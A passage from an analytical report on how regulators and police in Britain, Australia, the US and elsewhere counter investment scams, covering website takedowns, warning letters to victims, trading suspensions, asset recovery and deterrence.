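Fake versions of the FCA's own website also undermine its advice to check firms. The FCA's third alert in three months about scammers impersonating it, reported in June 2026, concerned a fraudulent website (Kenning, 2026, *Fraud website latest addition to growing list of FCA fakes*).

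The FCA could measure the effect of its warnings by comparing people who searched for a firm shortly before it was added to the Warning List with people who searched shortly after. If a smaller share of the second group paid the firm, the warning was probably the reason.

### Australia's takedowns

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has run a takedown service since July 2023. It refers suspicious websites to a contractor, which confirms that a site is malicious and then identifies who can help take it offline, according to Finance Magnates. The law firm Mallesons identifies the contractor as the British company Netcraft. Australian law also lets government bodies require internet providers to block a site, but Mallesons calls that process burdensome, partly because the agency must publish its requests.

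ASIC's totals have grown quickly. The two pairs of figures below cover overlapping periods and slightly different kinds of material.

| Period | Removals | What ASIC counted |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | 6,270 | Investment scam and phishing websites |
| January to December 2025 | 11,964 | Investment scam and phishing websites |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 6,915 | Scam websites, social media advertisements and phishing links |
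| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 19,400 | Scam websites, social media advertisements and phishing links |

The latest total includes 7,051 fake investment platforms, 151% more than the year before. ASIC put the 2025 average at 32 websites a day.

More removals could mean that ASIC is working harder, that there are more scams, or that each scam uses more websites. ASIC says scammers use generative AI to create vast networks of deepfake websites and endorsements. If a group that once built two sites can now build 20, ASIC could remove ten times as many sites without stopping any more scams. Monthly removals also vary widely. According to Finance Magnates, they fell 92%, from 751 in January 2024 to 62 in July, but this is weak evidence that scams fell by as much.

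Speed matters because victims can lose money over a period of weeks, as ASIC's *Investment scam website takedown capability* points out. However, ASIC's announcements do not say how long sites stayed online before removal or how many reappeared at a new address. Both affect how much money a takedown saves:

money saved = takings per day × days cut short × share of payments that do not move to a new site

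Suppose, with invented figures, that a site takes $1,000 a day and would have run for 40 days. Removing it after 10 days cuts off $30,000 of payments. If the fraudsters persuade victims to send 80% of that money through a replacement site, the takedown saves only $6,000. Removing the site after 30 days would save $2,000, with the same share redirected.

Fraudsters can replace a site for little more than $200, the price Gressel and colleagues heard for a copied trading website. At that price, replacing all 7,051 fake platforms would cost about $1.4 million, while Australians lost about $590 million (AU$837.7 million) to investment scams in 2025, according to Caproasia (2026). Losing a site therefore costs fraudsters almost nothing. Takedowns help mainly by interrupting payments and keeping new victims from finding the site.

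Takedowns may also remove false evidence. ASIC warns that scammers invent a brand and then publish news articles, reviews and websites that support it, so that people who search for the name are reassured. Removing those pages could help investors who try to check, but ASIC does not publish a separate count of them.

Australian loss figures can't yet show whether takedowns work. FStech's *ASIC warns AI is 'supercharging' online scams* puts losses to all scams at AU$2.18 billion in 2025, a year when ASIC nearly doubled its removals. Insurance Business' *NASC sweeps fraudulent websites off Australian internet* puts investment scam losses at AU$45.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, far below the 2025 average of AU$209 million a quarter. The fall is probably not real, because the 2026 figure appears to cover only reports to Scamwatch, the national reporting service. The National Anti-Scam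 Centre, which is separate from ASIC, removed 5,834 websites that quarter, a third of them fake gambling sites, according to the same article.

ASIC has also asked licensed firms to add their web addresses to its register to make it harder to misuse. Investors can then compare the address on the register with the one in their browser, which could expose a clone that copies everything else. The check would also help against scam sites that, according to ASIC, present an ordinary company number as an ASIC licence, a trick similar to the use of self-filed records in American cases.

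Britain publishes less detail. The FCA reported closing 1,600 websites in 2024 and having more than 50 apps removed from Apple's and Google's stores. As in Australia, the count doesn't show how many people had already paid.

### Letters to likely victims

Under Project Sunbird, which began in 2013, Western Australia's police searched financial intelligence for people sending money to five West African countries, and the state's consumer protection agency wrote directly to those who looked like victims. The first letter went to the household. If the payments continued, a second letter was addressed to the sender by name. The project had sent 4,708 letters by the end of 2015, according to WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*. Most of the recipients were probably victims of romance or advance-fee fraud, though some romance scams also led to fake investments.

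According to The Conversation, 66% of the 1,969 people who received a first letter between March 2013 and July 2014 stopped sending money, and another 14% sent less. Of those who carried on and received a second letter, 44% then stopped. In 2014–15, WA ScamNet found that 78% of people stopped in the three months after a first letter, but the share fell to 72% after further monitoring, so some had started again. In a similar national scheme, about 60% of recipients stopped for at least six weeks, though Scamwatch called those results early.

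None of these figures comes with a comparison group. The share of victims who stop after a letter includes some who would have stopped without one because they ran out of money, became suspicious, or listened to a relative.

*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial run with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail fraud. Inspectors had intercepted envelopes containing payments to scammers, most of whom ran fake lotteries or posed as psychics. The researchers randomly assigned the return addresses to three groups, then checked whether the same addresses appeared on newly intercepted envelopes over the next four months.

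| Group | Addresses | Paid a scammer again |
|---|---|---|
| No mailing | 766 | 219 (28.6%) |
| One warning letter | 763 | 200 (26.2%) |
| Warning letter and repeated follow-up mailings | 724 | 170 (23.5%) |

Repeated mailings cut the share of people who paid again by about five percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.029; Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*). The 2.4-point difference for a single letter could easily be due to chance. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a 22.4% reduction from repeated mailings. That figure matches the fall in the number of payers, from 219 to 170, but the group that received the mailings was smaller than the comparison group, so the rate fell by about 18%.

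In the American trial, more than 71% of the people who received nothing also did not appear to pay again, close to the 72% who stopped in Western Australia after a letter. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the American scams typically asked for $20 to $40 at a time and inspectors missed some payments. But the trial suggests that letters may have caused only a small part of the Australian drop.

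A small effect could still be worthwhile. In the American trial, the repeated mailings stopped about one household in 20 from paying again, and mailings are cheap. Investment fraud victims can lose tens of thousands of dollars at a time, so the same effect among them would save far more money. The letter might be less persuasive to them, however, because an investment club's "professor" can explain it away. Recovery scammers also write to victims in the name of regulators, so a genuine warning could look like another scam.

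Project Sunbird could also lose track of victims who kept paying in other ways. *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (Cross, 2016) reports that the project tracked payments to only five countries and for a limited time. Fraudsters were increasingly asking victims to send money to other countries or to an Australian bank account whose holder passed it on, and some victims had bought prepaid cards instead. Cross still supports the approach, and argues in *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation* (2016) that it can reduce repeat victimisation. Investment frauds now often collect cryptocurrency, so investigators would also need data from crypto exchanges.

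Evaluations in this field are often weak. In *What works in fraud prevention*, Prenzler reviewed 19 real-world projects and found that many measured results for a year or less before and after the change. He called for more experiments.

### Suspending trading and tightening listing rules

When fraudsters promote a real share, the SEC can suspend trading in it for up to ten business days. In the autumn of 2025 it suspended trading in the shares of several small companies based in Asia, citing possible manipulation through recommendations on social media.

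A trading suspension stops new victims from buying, but existing victims cannot sell until it ends. If the fraudsters have already sold, the price may collapse as soon as trading resumes. Suspending trading earlier would protect more people but could harm honest shareholders if the regulator were wrong. The SEC does not appear to have published an estimate of the losses that the 2025 suspensions prevented.

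Listing rules can make manipulation more expensive. In September 2025 Nasdaq proposed requiring many newly listed companies to have a public float worth at least $15 million, and companies operating mainly in China to raise at least $25 million when they list. In the hypothetical pump-and-dump described earlier, club members put $10 million into a stock with a $2 million float. The same money would move the price much less if the float were $15 million.

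Fraudsters could get around such a rule by having accomplices hold many of the supposedly public shares, or by promoting companies that listed before the rule changed. To see whether stricter rules reduce losses, researchers would have to track complaints about both new and older listings, because a drop in complaints about new listings might only mean that clubs had switched to older stocks.

### How much money comes back

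Victims are most likely to recover money that is stopped before it leaves the banking system. In July 2017, Hong Kong's police set up a squad to intercept scam proceeds. Over the next four and a half years it intercepted about HK$9 billion of nearly HK$29 billion, or 31%, according to Clifford Lo, a Hong Kong journalist. The figures cover internet, phone and investment scams and predate the current generation of AI tools. Intercepting money is only the first step towards returning it to victims.

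Recovery is much rarer once the money has gone abroad. SBS News reported that more than 150 Project Sunbird victims contacted the authorities in the project's early years after losing about AU$9.4 million in total, and that none had recovered any of it. The exception was a woman who received two refunds after investigators worked to freeze an overseas account and Nigerian authorities arrested a 26-year-old man. Officials described her case as unique.

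The FCA's own cases freeze only a small fraction of the money that British victims report losing to investment fraud. At the end of March 2026, the FCA had court orders freezing about £66 million, including £8.6 million under orders obtained in the previous 12 months. Victims reported £879.8 million in investment fraud losses to the police in 2025, about 100 times the amount newly frozen. The police and banks also freeze money, so the total frozen is higher.

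The FCA gives two different values for the six confiscation orders it obtained in 2025/26, £0.77 million in one place and £7.7 million in another. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of reported losses. The FCA also says it secured £82.1 million for consumers and investors, but £75.8 million of that was redress it required firms to pay. Redress depends on finding a real business that can pay, which rules out most clone firms.

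American authorities have seized much larger sums, including more than $200 million in the China Liberal Education case, where the fraudsters sold real shares and a brokerage firm could raise the alarm. But the Morocoin investors' money had gone overseas long before the SEC sued.

The largest seizure linked to scam compounds came in October 2025. US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, over compounds that allegedly used forced labour, and asked a court to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. That is more than Americans reported losing to investment fraud in 2025. If the court agrees, the coins would first go to the government, and victims would then have to show that their money was part of the fraud. This may be difficult because many paid years ago through several wallets.

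### How long cases take and whom they reach

Of the 36 enforcement operations that the FCA closed in 2025/26, 15 had been open for more than five years, and 16 ended without further action. Some of the long cases had unpaid confiscation orders, which keep a criminal case open until the offender pays. The FCA is trying to work faster, and between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations reached a public outcome within 16 months. These operations include insider dealing and failures by licensed firms, so they are only a rough guide to impersonation cases.

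The SEC has moved faster against fake advisers, but it still sued roughly two years or more after the alleged frauds began. In that time, an investment club can repeatedly recruit members, take their money and close.

Part of the delay comes from tracing the money. Smith told Congress that reconstructing the transactions often takes months or years, and that even determining which agency has jurisdiction can be difficult. Fraudsters often operate from, or move money through, countries that lack the means to investigate financial fraud or have few arrangements for cooperating with the United States.

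Regulators help each other across borders. In 2025/26 the FCA received 341 requests under IOSCO's cooperation agreement and made or supported 138 of its own. But information about a suspect is of limited use if the suspect's country won't make an arrest. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 but sent him to China instead of the United States.

Arrest and conviction totals can also overstate action against impersonators. An international week of action against finfluencers in June 2025 led to three arrests and six criminal proceedings, according to the FCA. These cases mostly concern people who promote investments under their own names, and they are much easier to find than someone posing as a regulator from abroad. The FCA's 17 convictions in 2025/26 include insider dealing, money laundering and data protection offences, so not all of them are for impersonation.

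South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) completed 678 investigations in 2025/26, up from 633, and imposed penalties of R2.89 billion on 76 people and companies, according to Malinga (2026), in *FSCA targets deepfakes in financial scams crackdown*. Although the headline focuses on deepfakes, the FSCA attributes the sharp increase in penalties largely to misconduct by financial advisers, market abuse and failures to prevent money laundering.

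The FSCA treats deepfake fraud as a priority, and fraudsters have impersonated its commissioner and staff. But Malinga gives no figures for deepfake cases or for money returned to victims. The FSCA may also never collect a penalty from an offender who has hidden the money or left the country.

### Whether enforcement deters fraudsters

Enforcement can reduce fraud by depriving fraudsters of money, equipment or people, or by deterring others. The published figures are of little use for measuring deterrence, because nobody knows how many people would have started a fraud without the threat of punishment.

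The threat of punishment probably does little to deter organisers who work abroad. They can expect years to pass before anyone brings a case, and the defendant may be a shell company they have already abandoned. If police raid a compound, the people they find will include trafficked workers who were forced to commit the fraud.

Intercepting payments has a more predictable effect on fraudsters' profits. At Hong Kong's rate of interception, they keep HK$69 of every HK$100 that victims send. If a scam costs HK$30 to run, a hypothetical figure, interception cuts its profit from HK$70 to HK$39, so it is still profitable. Generative AI could offset some of that loss by making scams cheaper to run, while banks and police could increase it by intercepting payments sooner.

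Fraudsters respond to obstacles, as when they changed payment routes in Australia, but this does not show that fear of prison makes them give up fraud.

Penalties are more likely to deter people and companies with something to lose in the country that imposes them. In Britain, the reality television personality Aaron Chalmers pleaded guilty in 2026 to illegally promoting investments on social media, a case that other British influencers are likely to notice. Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan after calculating that the fines would exceed its profit there. An anonymous caller with a cloned voice and a foreign crypto wallet has much less reason to fear prosecution or fines.
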